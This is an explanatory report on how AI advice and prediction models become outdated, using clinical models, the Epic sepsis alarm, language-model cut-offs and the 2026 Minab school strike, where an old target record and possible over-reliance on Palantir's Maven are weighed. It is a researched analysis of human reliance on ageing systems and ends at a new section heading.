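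The lasting error here is under-reliance, because the AI had gone back to normal. At the plant, mechanics who had noticed several of the adviser's confident mistakes might ignore it long after the contractor had corrected its data. However, the whole game took less than seven minutes on average, and Dhuliawala and colleagues note that longer gaps between uses might weaken the reaction.

The strong response in this game is compatible with the weak response to Ding's chatbot, because the game showed people every error immediately and charged them money for misjudging the advice, while the chatbot's users had to find the faults themselves.

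### Slow decline and errors in only a few cases

An abrupt drop in the quality of AI advice is much easier to detect than most declines caused by outdated data. The average number of bad suggestions per five chess puzzles rose from one to four. The error rate of the plant's adviser rose by a larger factor, from one in 500 answers to one in 50, but five answers still contain only 0.1 errors on average. At that rate, even a mechanic who found out whether each answer was right would have an even chance of seeing no errors in the first 35.

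If the error rate instead climbs steadily between the same two values over 1,000 answers, the mechanic reaches an even chance of having met an error only after about 190 answers. The error rate passes the break-even point for checking, 0.005, at about answer 167. By then the mechanic has a 44% chance of having met at least one error, compared with 28% if the rate had not changed, so worsening advice is hard to tell from bad luck. The slow decline does less harm over the first 1,000 answers, with about 11 errors instead of 20, but a mechanic who waits for a visible drop in quality may never see one.

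When an AI's errors are confined to one kind of question, people may misjudge which questions are affected. In another version of the betting game, the AI made its confident errors only on maths questions for some participants and only on trivia for others. Estimated bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected type and by 0.53 cents on the other, where the AI had not made these errors, so people distinguished between the types only partly. A mechanic who reacted in the same way to bad answers about housing bolts would also lose some confidence in the good answers about everything else. The game labelled each question as trivia or maths, which made the affected type easy to identify, but the adviser has no label for "aluminium pumps".

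None of these experiments lowered the quality of advice gradually, and none drew its wrong advice from records that had once been correct. They therefore give the least evidence about the kind of ageing that operators are likely to find hardest to notice. *When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?* provides the nearest evidence on longer use. It reports six studies, each with three sessions, in which people used a credit-rating AI that outperformed them. As they gained experience, their own first estimates moved closer to the AI's advice. This shift helps while the AI is more accurate than its users, but with a slowly ageing system it could make errors harder to notice, because a gap between a person's own estimate and the advice is one of the few signs that something has gone wrong. An experiment could test this by lowering the AI's accuracy a few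 points per session and delaying the feedback.

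## Measurements of AI systems as their data age

In the chess experiment, the AI's advice got much worse between one puzzle and the next. Researchers measure how fast real systems decline by running them on records from successive years. Hospital records work well for this because they include both the information a model would have received and what later happened to each patient.

### How researchers measure ageing

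In a typical test, a researcher trains a model on records from one period, freezes it, and runs it on records from later periods. The researcher then reports discrimination and calibration separately. Discrimination is how well the model ranks cases. Its usual measure is the AUC. Calibration, in the statisticians' sense, concerns the probabilities themselves, and one simple measure of it is the ratio of observed to expected events:

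$$\frac{O}{E} = \frac{\sum_i y_i}{\sum_i \hat{p}_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened in case $i$ and 0 if it did not, and $\hat{p}_i$ is the model's predicted probability of the event. A ratio of 1 means the probabilities are right on average, and a ratio of 0.5 means the model predicted twice as many events as occurred.

Suppose four pumps have true chances of failing this year of 1%, 2%, 4% and 8%, and an ageing model estimates them at 2%, 4%, 8% and 16%. The model still ranks the pumps correctly, so a manager can use it to decide which one to inspect first. But if the manager replaces the bearings whenever the estimated risk exceeds 5%, the pump with a true risk of 4% will get new bearings unnecessarily.

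A model's AUC can fall even if the model has not aged, because patients who are more alike are harder to rank. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* cites a study of 104 heart disease models whose median AUC was 0.76 in the data used to build them and 0.64 in new data from clinical trials. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised the second figure to 0.68, so about a third of the drop came from the trials having more uniform patients. A hospital whose patients become more alike over the years could see a similar drop without any change in how the disease works.

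### Risk estimates go wrong before rankings do

Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven models to predict which patients would develop kidney injury in hospital. They used a different statistical or machine-learning method for each, and trained them all on 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. They then tested the models on admissions up to 2012. The AUC stayed at roughly 0.75, but every model overestimated the risk, and the overestimates grew.

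Over those years, the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. A model that kept predicting 7.7% on average would have ended up overestimating the rate by about 24%. Patients were also getting older, and more of them had a history of diabetes or cancer, which may have pushed the predictions up while the true rate fell. Overestimation increased over time in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the random forest and neural network models.

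The same group (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2018) later compared seven methods again in *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality*, this time for predicting deaths within 30 days of admission. The models were built on 2006 admissions, and their calibration also drifted.

EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, overestimated deaths by a wider margin as its data aged. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* summarises its record over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, EuroSCORE predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Its AUC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline.

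A surgeon in 2011 who took the score literally would have told the average patient that the operation was 2.7 times as dangerous as it was. The predictions were already 1.4 times too high at the beginning, so ageing roughly doubled an existing error. Predictions rose because patients were older and more of them had recently had a heart attack, while deaths fell, probably because anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare had improved. Newer methods have not removed the problem. Guan and colleagues cite a study of British heart surgery from 2012 to 2019 that found strong evidence of decline in machine-learning models.

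*Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* (2026) found much the same pattern in a model built from a 2016 American health survey to predict severe tooth loss. On the 2024 edition of the survey, the model's AUC fell only from 0.864 to 0.850, but its ratio of observed to expected cases fell from 1.01 to 0.79, so it predicted about 27% too many cases.

The researchers also ran the unchanged model on a different national survey, where the ratio was 1.35, meaning the model predicted too few cases. Switching surveys changed the calibration more than eight years had, and in the opposite direction. If an analyst had changed both the year and the survey at once, the two errors might have partly cancelled.

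Poor calibration is often easy to correct once the outcomes are known. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) reports the expected calibration error of credit models on data from a different period. This error is the average gap between predicted and actual rates across groups of cases sorted by predicted risk. It was 7 to 8 percentage points, and recalibration removed between 64% and 93% of it. The recalibration used outcomes from the test period itself, which a lender deciding on a loan today doesn't have and may wait years for.

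The random forest models in the credit study gave probabilities that were too close to 0 or 1 on data from the other period. They did the same on data from their own period, so the passage of time could not have caused the fault. Anyone who had tested the models only on the later data would have mistaken the fault for an effect of ageing.

### How often models decline, and how fast

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, looked for decline across many kinds of data. They paired four standard types of model with 32 datasets, which gave 128 combinations, and simulated 20,000 deployments. In each simulation they trained a model on one year of data up to a random date $t_0$ and tested it a random time $\Delta t$ later. They measured the relative error

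$$E_{\text{rel}}(\Delta t) = \frac{\text{MSE}(t_0 + \Delta t)}{\text{MSE}(t_0)}$$

where MSE is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual values. A relative error of 2 means that the squared error has doubled since training. Vela and colleagues kept only combinations that predicted well to begin with, and left out datasets with abrupt changes. They still found decline in 91% of the combinations.

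*High Time for Pathology AI* cautions that this often-quoted figure does not estimate the share of pathology tools that will degrade. One reason for caution is that 15 of the 32 datasets recorded flight delays at American airports and 11 recorded share prices, so these two subjects supplied four-fifths of the evidence. Share prices also make errors harder to compare over time. If a price doubles and a model's percentage error stays the same, its squared error in dollars quadruples, even though the model is no worse for an investor.

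How the models declined is more informative than how many did. On one dataset, a neural network predicted accurately for a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate. A supervisor who watched only the incoming data would have had no reason to expect one model to deteriorate and not the other. In other cases, the typical error barely changed, but the gap between the best and worst predictions widened. An operator who judges a system by its typical performance would not notice that its worst errors were growing.

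Hospital models can last much longer than the 91% figure might suggest. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a 2026 study of Hong Kong's public hospitals, compared models that were each trained on a single year of data, from 2008 to 2017. All were tested on patients from 2018, so differences between groups of test patients could not affect the comparison. The model trained on ten-year-old data had an AUC of 0.852, against 0.878 for the one trained on data from the year before. The model trained on 2013 data scored highest, at 0.881. AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, and a model can keep ranking them well while its predicted percentages become badly wrong, as happened with EuroSCORE.

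Training on the latest data doesn't guarantee that a model will keep performing well, either. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) compares several training methods, using models trained at one American health system, Mass General Brigham, and tested at another, Duke. The baseline was a new model tested on data from its own year.

| Training method | Loss after 2 years | Loss after 8 years |
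|---|---|---|
| Most recent year only | 11.5% | not given here |
| TransGLM | 5.7% | 24.8% |
| ADAPT | 2.6% | not given here |
| Maximin | not given here | 1.8% |

A model trained only on the most recent year of data declined fastest over two years, probably because a single year contains patterns that don't last. Maximin declined very little over eight years, but it also had the lowest worst-case AUC, 0.731, and a model that starts out weak can decline slowly because it has less performance to lose. The researchers who tested ADAPT also developed it, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

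Choosing what to measure is harder when a model is in live use. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* examines a risk score that the Department of Veterans Affairs calculates for its patients across the country. The researchers used one score per patient per year, calculated in December, so they could not see changes within a year. They tracked changes in the algorithm's inputs but did not measure whether the same inputs had come to predict different outcomes (concept drift).

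### The Epic sepsis model

An AI system may perform poorly in live use for reasons unrelated to the age of its data, as happened with one widely used sepsis alarm. Epic Systems, an American company that sells patient-record software, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

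*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing. At an alert threshold of 6, it flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. By these counts, about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis.

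Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. A difference in definitions explains the gap between Epic's figures and the Michigan result better than ageing does, since the Michigan data begin in the year of the model's release. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes alone, which he considers too imprecise to be useful to a hospital or its patients.

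The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so part of the score reflected what the staff already suspected. Another Michigan study tested the model on data from before patients had received treatment or medical tests, and it did no better than a coin toss, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024). Retraining such a model on newer records would not fix this fault.

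Its performance also varied greatly between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, worse than guessing, to 0.83. Much of the trouble therefore came from a poor match between the model and the hospital.

The COVID-19 pandemic changed hospital data. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the three weeks before and the three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, as hospitals cancelled planned operations. But daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

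Emptier wards can explain only part of that increase. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would be 14%. The rest must have come from sicker patients, from the way COVID-19 affected the score, or from both. The study did not measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been false or correct warnings about very ill people. Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. A change in the number of alerts is far easier to notice than a change in the share that are correct.

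Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different type of model, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original, which ran in the background on the same patients.

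| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | AUC | Flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

A hospital could easily misapply the model by copying another hospital's threshold. A threshold of 37 catches 60% of sepsis cases at Emory, but Michigan has to set its threshold at 14 to catch the same share. If Michigan used Emory's threshold, it would miss more than 40% of cases. Even with the right threshold, between three-quarters and seven-eighths of flagged visits did not involve sepsis.

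The comparison also offers a rough check on whether the first version got worse with age. Its AUC at Michigan was 0.63 in 2018 and 2019. In the later study, where the Michigan data come from 2024 and 2025, the lowest AUC at any of the four systems was 0.65. So its ranking of Michigan patients shows no sign of decline. This is weak evidence, because the two studies defined sepsis differently and excluded different patients, but it suggests that the model was a poor fit from the start.

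The researchers collected their data directly after each hospital switched to the second version, so we don't know how well its performance will last. They also could not separate the benefit of the second version from that of local tuning. In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 organisations used the second version and more than 100 still used the original.

### Where a language model's knowledge stops

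Developers usually state a language model's knowledge cut-off as one date. That date says how recent the newest training text is, but not how much of the text is recent. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, devised a way to estimate the effective cut-off, the date to which a model's knowledge of a particular source actually corresponds. They took dated versions of the same documents, such as successive versions of Wikipedia pages, and measured how well a model predicted the words in each. The measure is perplexity:

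$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$ is the probability the model assigns to each word given the words before it. Perplexity is lower for text the model predicts better. The effective cut-off for a source is the month whose versions have the lowest perplexity.

Cheng and colleagues found that effective cut-offs often differed from the stated ones and traced the difference to the training data. New collections of web pages contain a lot of old text because old pages stay online and people copy them. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their software misses copies that differ slightly, so several old versions of a page can remain.

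A hypothetical example shows how far a model's effective cut-off can lag behind its stated one. Suppose people write 100 web pages a year about a pump, and for ten years every page gives a torque of 60 newton-metres. The maker then changes the housing, and every new page gives 40. The training data for a model built a year later would include 1,000 pages with the old figure and 100 with the new one. If this model and later ones repeat the majority figure, they will answer 60 until the new pages outnumber the old, ten years after the change. If one new page in five still copies the old figure, this takes almost 17 years. Real models do better when the text marks one figure as a replacement for the other, but a stated cut-off a year after the change would not guarantee a mechanic a current answer.

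A model's answers can also change when the facts haven't. Guan and colleagues cite a study that gave GPT-4 the same radiology exam questions twice, several months apart. GPT-4 gave a different answer to 25.5% of them the second time. One suggested cause is that the developer had tuned the model for other goals, which made it worse at this task. The figure includes all changed answers, not only those that became wrong, and some would probably have changed even on the same day because language models choose their words partly at random. GPT-4 is several generations old, but a hospital that tests any hosted model once and relies on the result runs the same risk.

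### When an old answer is likely to come to light

Outdated answers do less damage in fields where people discover them sooner. If a programmer uses a function that a software library no longer includes, the program stops with an error message. The message comes from the library, not the AI, so it is a situational check that takes almost no effort. The programmer doesn't get this check when the library's makers advise against a function but have not yet removed it, because the program still runs.

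Medicine and law have no equivalent of software's error messages. A doctor who follows a superseded guideline may see nothing unusual, because most patients recover under the old treatment too. A lawyer who relies on a repealed rule may learn of the repeal only when an opponent objects. Suppose a model gives outdated answers to 5% of questions in software, medicine and law. If running the program exposes 90% of the outdated software answers, 0.5% of all software answers can still cause lasting trouble, compared with the full 5% in medicine and law unless someone looks up the current rule.

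Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger collected 317 reversals covering all of these fields, but their experiment measured how an old document affects a model that already knows the new answer. It didn't measure how often models working alone answer from old knowledge, which depends on how much each field has changed since the cut-off.

### What search changes

Adding search to a model shifts the source of error from its parameters to the documents it retrieves. Search helps with changes that happened after the training data was collected, but it can make answers worse for earlier changes that the model has already learned.

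The figures from Ahmed and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the balance. With only the superseded document in view, the Llama model lost 30% of its correct answers. Let $m$ be the share of questions that a model can answer correctly alone, and $q$ the chance that the search returns the current document and not the old one. Assume that the model always follows a current document and that an old one never helps it. Search then improves accuracy when

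$$(1-m)\,q > 0.3\,m\,(1-q)$$

The left side is the gain on questions the model would have got wrong, and the right side is the loss on questions it would have got right. If the model would answer half the questions correctly without search, search helps as long as it returns the current document at least 23% of the time. If the model would answer 90% correctly, search has to return the current document at least 73% of the time. The more accurate the model, the more up to date the document store must be for search to help, so a company that upgrades its model without updating its manuals may gain less than it expects.

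Old documents can easily crowd a new one out of search results. Suppose a plant's document store holds ten old work orders and manual pages that give a value of 60 and one new page that gives 40, all equally similar to the question. If the search returns three of the eleven at random, it misses the new page 73% of the time. The model then receives only the old value, and a mechanic who opens the three documents to check the answer will find 60 in all of them.

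When the old and new documents both appear, the model has to choose between them. The small experiment by Siavoshian and colleagues showed that dates make this much easier, but it supplied the relevant records, each with a date. Many manuals, wikis and scanned work orders have no reliable date, or only the date of a minor edit such as a spelling correction.

The two experiments also tested few models. Larger models released in 2026 may be better at identifying old documents, but no model can detect a reversal that is in neither its training data nor the search results.

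### From a wrong output to a wrong decision

An outdated output becomes an operator's mistake only if someone acts on it. Among $N$ pieces of advice, the number of mistakes is

$$N \times p \times f \times k$$

where $p$ is the share of advice that is wrong, $f$ is the share of wrong advice that operators follow, and $k$ is the share of those cases in which the error changes what they do. Nearly all the studies above measure $p$ or something close to it. Suppose $p$ doubles from 2% to 4%, but operators become suspicious and $f$ falls from 80% to 40%. With $k$ at 1, there are 16 mistakes per 1,000 pieces of advice both before and after. If $p$ stays at 2% and $f$ rises from 40% to 80%, mistakes double although the model has not changed at all.

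In the 2021 validation, the sepsis model missed 1,709 patients with sepsis. All of these could have been omission errors if staff took the lack of an alert as reassurance, or none if staff watched their patients as closely as before. Only 183 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis had an alert and had not received timely antibiotics. The alerts could most plausibly have helped these patients, but the count doesn't show whether anyone responded to them.

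The 2026 validation compares the timing of the second version's alerts with the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood test. For the patients it correctly flagged, the typical alert came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before that sign. The study was not designed to show whether patients did better as a result. It also counts a patient as having sepsis only if someone orders a culture and gives antibiotics, so an alert that prompts a doctor to do both is more likely to be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the hospitals switched models, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

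*Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality*, a 2026 study of a model that predicts death after surgery, documents cases in which clinicians intervened because of the model's output. The researchers built the model into a hospital's patient records, but clinicians used it in only a subset of cases during the pilot. The AUC was somewhat lower than in the original tests. This drop may not be due to aging data, because the original patients included people who went home the same day, while the new ones were inpatients. To count mistakes from outdated advice, a hospital would need to keep similar records for several years, noting what the model advised, what the clinician did, and whether the advice was still right.

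## The missile strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the day the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary US military investigation had found the United States responsible. Officers had targeted the building because their data still listed it as part of a naval base. The error was in reference data, so retraining an AI model would not have corrected it.

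Satellite images document the school's history, but nearly everything known about how the Americans came to target it comes from officials who spoke anonymously to reporters. President Trump at first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawk missiles. By 22 November the Pentagon still had not officially named a cause, according to an Atlantic article cited in 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026).

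### From an old record to a strike

The school building once stood inside a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) navy. The New York Times compared satellite images and found that the building was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The images also show that the watchtowers had been removed and that the school had three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. Air Force Times notes that the school had its own website and was active on social media. The rest of the block remained a naval base, so the old classification was still correct for the neighbouring buildings.

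In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, explains that the note never reached the commanders because the analyst used a digital tool with no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. In a letter to the defence secretary on 24 July, Senator Tim Kaine complained that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" and asked what happens when an analyst raises a concern (Kaine, 2026).

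The system's central database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office had pointed out long-standing deficiencies by 2020. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative one.

The Decoder, citing the New York Times, also reports that the imagery was seven years old. If that is right, the images dated from about 2019, at least three years after the fence went up. They should then have shown a separate compound, which would mean the label was more out of date than the images.

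The Defense Intelligence Agency sent US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, data with a code that marked the school building as a military target. Central Command's officers used the data to set the coordinates. When such data are old, intelligence officers are supposed to verify the target with newer imagery or data from another agency. The New York Times's sources could not say why nobody had done so.

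A former senior defence official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said that specialists designate buildings as targets years in advance. An entry may then go unreviewed until planners consider a strike, which makes the check just before the strike especially important.

Staff had little time to check each target in February. The New Indian Express, drawing on a Bloomberg investigation, reports that diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the attack and that staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. If a command had 600 hours of reviewers' time, an increase from 100 targets to 1,000 would cut the time for each from six hours to 36 minutes.

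Analysts had to choose which records to update. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) cites CNN's sources as saying that they began with mobile and higher-threat sites, which left fixed sites largely unverified. This order makes sense for finding targets, since a missile launcher may have moved. But a building's use can change too, and an outdated record can then direct an accurate missile at a building that civilians now use.

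Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the proposed target. Officials told Bloomberg that confidence in the military classification stayed high throughout. Like checks against the plant's tablet, reviews that all start from the same wrong entry are unlikely to expose it. *When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the strike, argues that the military lawyers' review could not have exposed the error if it started from the old classification.

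Central Command had a team for reducing civilian harm, which might have asked different questions about the Minab site. But the Pentagon had cut the team from ten people to one, and Bloomberg's sources said nobody on it reviewed the site. Officials later refilled a handful of the posts for the Iran campaign, according to Straight Arrow News.

The missiles hit during the morning session. Just Security reports that there were three, and that the second hit a prayer room where the principal had moved pupils after the first. According to Hindustan Times, Bloomberg's sources spoke of two Tomahawks.

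### How many people died

The most detailed count comes from Minab's prosecutor, who announced a final toll of 156 in early April, according to DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026). The prosecutor counted 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child. The investigative outlet Drop Site News, whose reporters interviewed parents, teachers and rescuers, gives the same total in WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Other figures appear in Reuters (2026), Cohen's CNN report *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, and The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

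| Who gives the figure | Deaths | Children among them | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's UN ambassador in Geneva | No total | 150 pupils | Reuters |
| Iranian officials, in March | At least 175 | Most | The New York Times |
| UN and Iranian officials | At least 168 | More than 100 under 12 | Air Force Times |
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 | Cohen |
| Minab's prosecutor, in April | 156 | 120 | DeCamp |
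| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 | Straight Arrow News |
| Bloomberg | More than 150 | At least 123 | The Straits Times |
| UN-backed fact-finding mission | More than 150 | No figure | Hindustan Times |

The number 168 appears once as the total death toll and once as the number of children killed, so somebody may have confused the two. The prosecutor's later, itemised toll looks the most reliable. Amnesty's figure matches it but may come from the same count, in which case it adds little support.

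### What Maven and Claude did

The Maven Smart System is software from the American company Palantir that combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence. Military staff can use it to plan a strike in minutes instead of hours or days. It can also suggest and rank possible targets and help choose the weapon (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials who said that the Pentagon used the system in this campaign to identify the most important targets.

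Reports differ on the role of Claude, the Anthropic language model that works with Maven. The Decoder says that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times says that Claude "does not directly create targets" and helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti describes it only as scanning and summarising documents. The former defence official quoted by Reader Supported News may reconcile these accounts by explaining that planners can use Claude to draw up a list from entries already in the target database. This could be described as suggesting targets without creating any.

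No available report shows that an AI system independently chose the school. The building's military label came from the Defense Intelligence Agency, and Albergotti's sources say the compound was probably on a list that the US had compiled over decades. Maven or Claude is therefore unlikely to have been the first to propose the site. Maven may still have ranked it highly enough for a first-day strike, or only displayed the old label to people who believed it. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether staff had used Maven to identify the school as a target.

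Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, has said that humans keep the final authority over what to attack. Even with that authority, a person may rely too heavily on AI by approving a ranked list without checking what is on it.

### Five accounts of the mistake

CNN reported in July that the Pentagon's targeting systems had carried warnings about old records. The message, as Common Dreams quotes it, was that the targets "needed to be re-vetted". Three unnamed sources said that senior commanders approved targets anyway, and two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". If this is right, the commanders knowingly skipped a situational check. Automation bias describes that poorly, because they overrode the system's warning.

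Planners could have left unverified fixed sites off the first day's list, since buildings don't move. The commanders might answer that the warnings were too common to be useful. According to CNN, much of the intelligence behind the first day's targets was more than ten years old, so acting on every warning would have delayed a large part of the attack. Leaving out only the unverified fixed sites would still have lost some surprise, but that loss seems less serious than the risk of hitting a school.

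Bloomberg reported in September that, according to officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation, some lower-level Central Command staff relied too heavily on AI and expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. When no flag appeared, they would have assumed the record was sound. The breast-screening readers made the same kind of omission error when the AI left a cancer unmarked.

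CNN's and Bloomberg's accounts may both be right, even though one says that commanders overrode warnings and the other that staff had none. The warnings were in the databases and the platform for developing targets, but nobody has reported whether they also appeared on Maven's screens. Senior commanders may have seen them while staff working in Maven saw an entry with no warning. It is also unclear whether the warning was on the school's own record or applied to the Iranian list as a whole.

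Palantir says that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software was to blame. The company has an interest in saying so, but its statement is consistent with Bloomberg's account. If Maven was never meant to check how old a record was, staff who relied on it for that were misapplying it. Palantir's denial doesn't settle whether anyone had told staff what the system left out.

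Former military officials and unnamed sources told Albergotti in March that people, not AI, were to blame. They said analysts had failed to notice changes in the imagery, or had missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Officials who spoke to The New York Times also thought human error more likely than a failure of new technology. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search could have found the school. That is true of an AI system told to search, but one that reads the target database and ranks its entries would repeat the old label.

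| Account | Mistake it implies | What might have addressed it |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst's note never reached the database (unnamed officials) | Outdated reference data | A link between the two systems that puts a target on hold when an analyst questions it |
| Commanders overrode warnings (CNN's unnamed sources) | A situational check skipped knowingly | No approval of an expired record until someone has seen current imagery |
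| Staff expected Maven to flag old data (Bloomberg's unnamed officials) | Omission error | Telling staff what Maven doesn't check, and looking at current imagery even when there is no flag |
| Maven was not meant to test the data (Palantir) | Misapplication, if staff used it as a test | Naming who must confirm that each record is current |
| People missed visible changes (former officials and unnamed sources) | Human error that needs no AI | Routine comparison of old and new images, and a search of public sources |

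The evidence that the record was outdated is stronger than the evidence of over-reliance on AI. Satellite images and several news organisations support the claim that the record was outdated, and even Trump has conceded it "is possible" that old intelligence contributed. The claim of over-reliance on AI comes from unnamed officials cited by Bloomberg, though they had taken part in the investigation. Agreement between outlets is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the same few officials may have spoken to more than one of them.

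The US military made a similar mistake without modern AI in 1999, when the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the resulting airstrike killed three people. The error at Minab could therefore have happened without AI, though AI may have made such errors more likely by helping planners prepare more targets than people could properly review.

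Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's Project Maven, warned in March that reliance on machine outputs could short-circuit "critical human review". He later told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. US doctrine includes an optional step for verifying intelligence, called target vetting, but it remains unclear whether Central Command used it before the strike.

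The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to confirm that a target is military, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows that the US did not. The UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime because it was indiscriminate. Just Security had argued that a database error falls short of the intent a war crime requires, and that dereliction of duty under US military law was a more realistic charge. Its analysis assumed that no commander had received a specific warning. CNN's report weakens that assumption somewhat, although a warning that a record is old is less specific than a warning that the building is a school.

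### What changed afterwards

The rest of the military has learned less from the investigation than it could have. An officer from outside Central Command submitted findings in April, but CNN's sources said Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the interviews revealed, while commanders were still launching strikes on Iran. They also said nobody had ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review. In October, people familiar with the Pentagon's plans told Bloomberg that the Pentagon would hold back the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force the Pentagon to release it.

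Palantir has built new tools for Maven. A source told Bloomberg that the tools check the intelligence behind a target again for inconsistencies, or facts that would rule the target out, that human reviewers may have missed. Some targeting experts want an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any anomaly.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 5 of 1,000 targets have become civilian buildings, and a tool of this kind catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the real military sites. It would flag 4 civilian buildings and about 50 military sites. Reviewers with 600 hours could then spend about 11 hours on each flagged target instead of 36 minutes on every target.

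Those benefits depend on the tool's sources. If it uses only the target database, it will find the same label as everyone else, and it might not have flagged the school at Minab. Current imagery, public maps and notes from unconnected intelligence tools would give it a chance of finding what the database lacks. Even with those sources, it doesn't flag one civilian building in this example. Staff who expected Maven to catch old records before it had the new tools will have more reason to expect that now. They may not look at that building unless someone also checks a sample of the unflagged targets by hand.

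## Incidents in companies and military intelligence, and what surveys add

Three other incidents in which people acted on wrong AI advice became public in 2026. The incidents at Amazon and Meta came to light in March, and CNN revealed the third, a mistake in US military intelligence, in September. Only Amazon has said that its AI tool relied on outdated information, so the other two cases are evidence about unchecked advice, not old data.

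### Advice from an old wiki at Amazon

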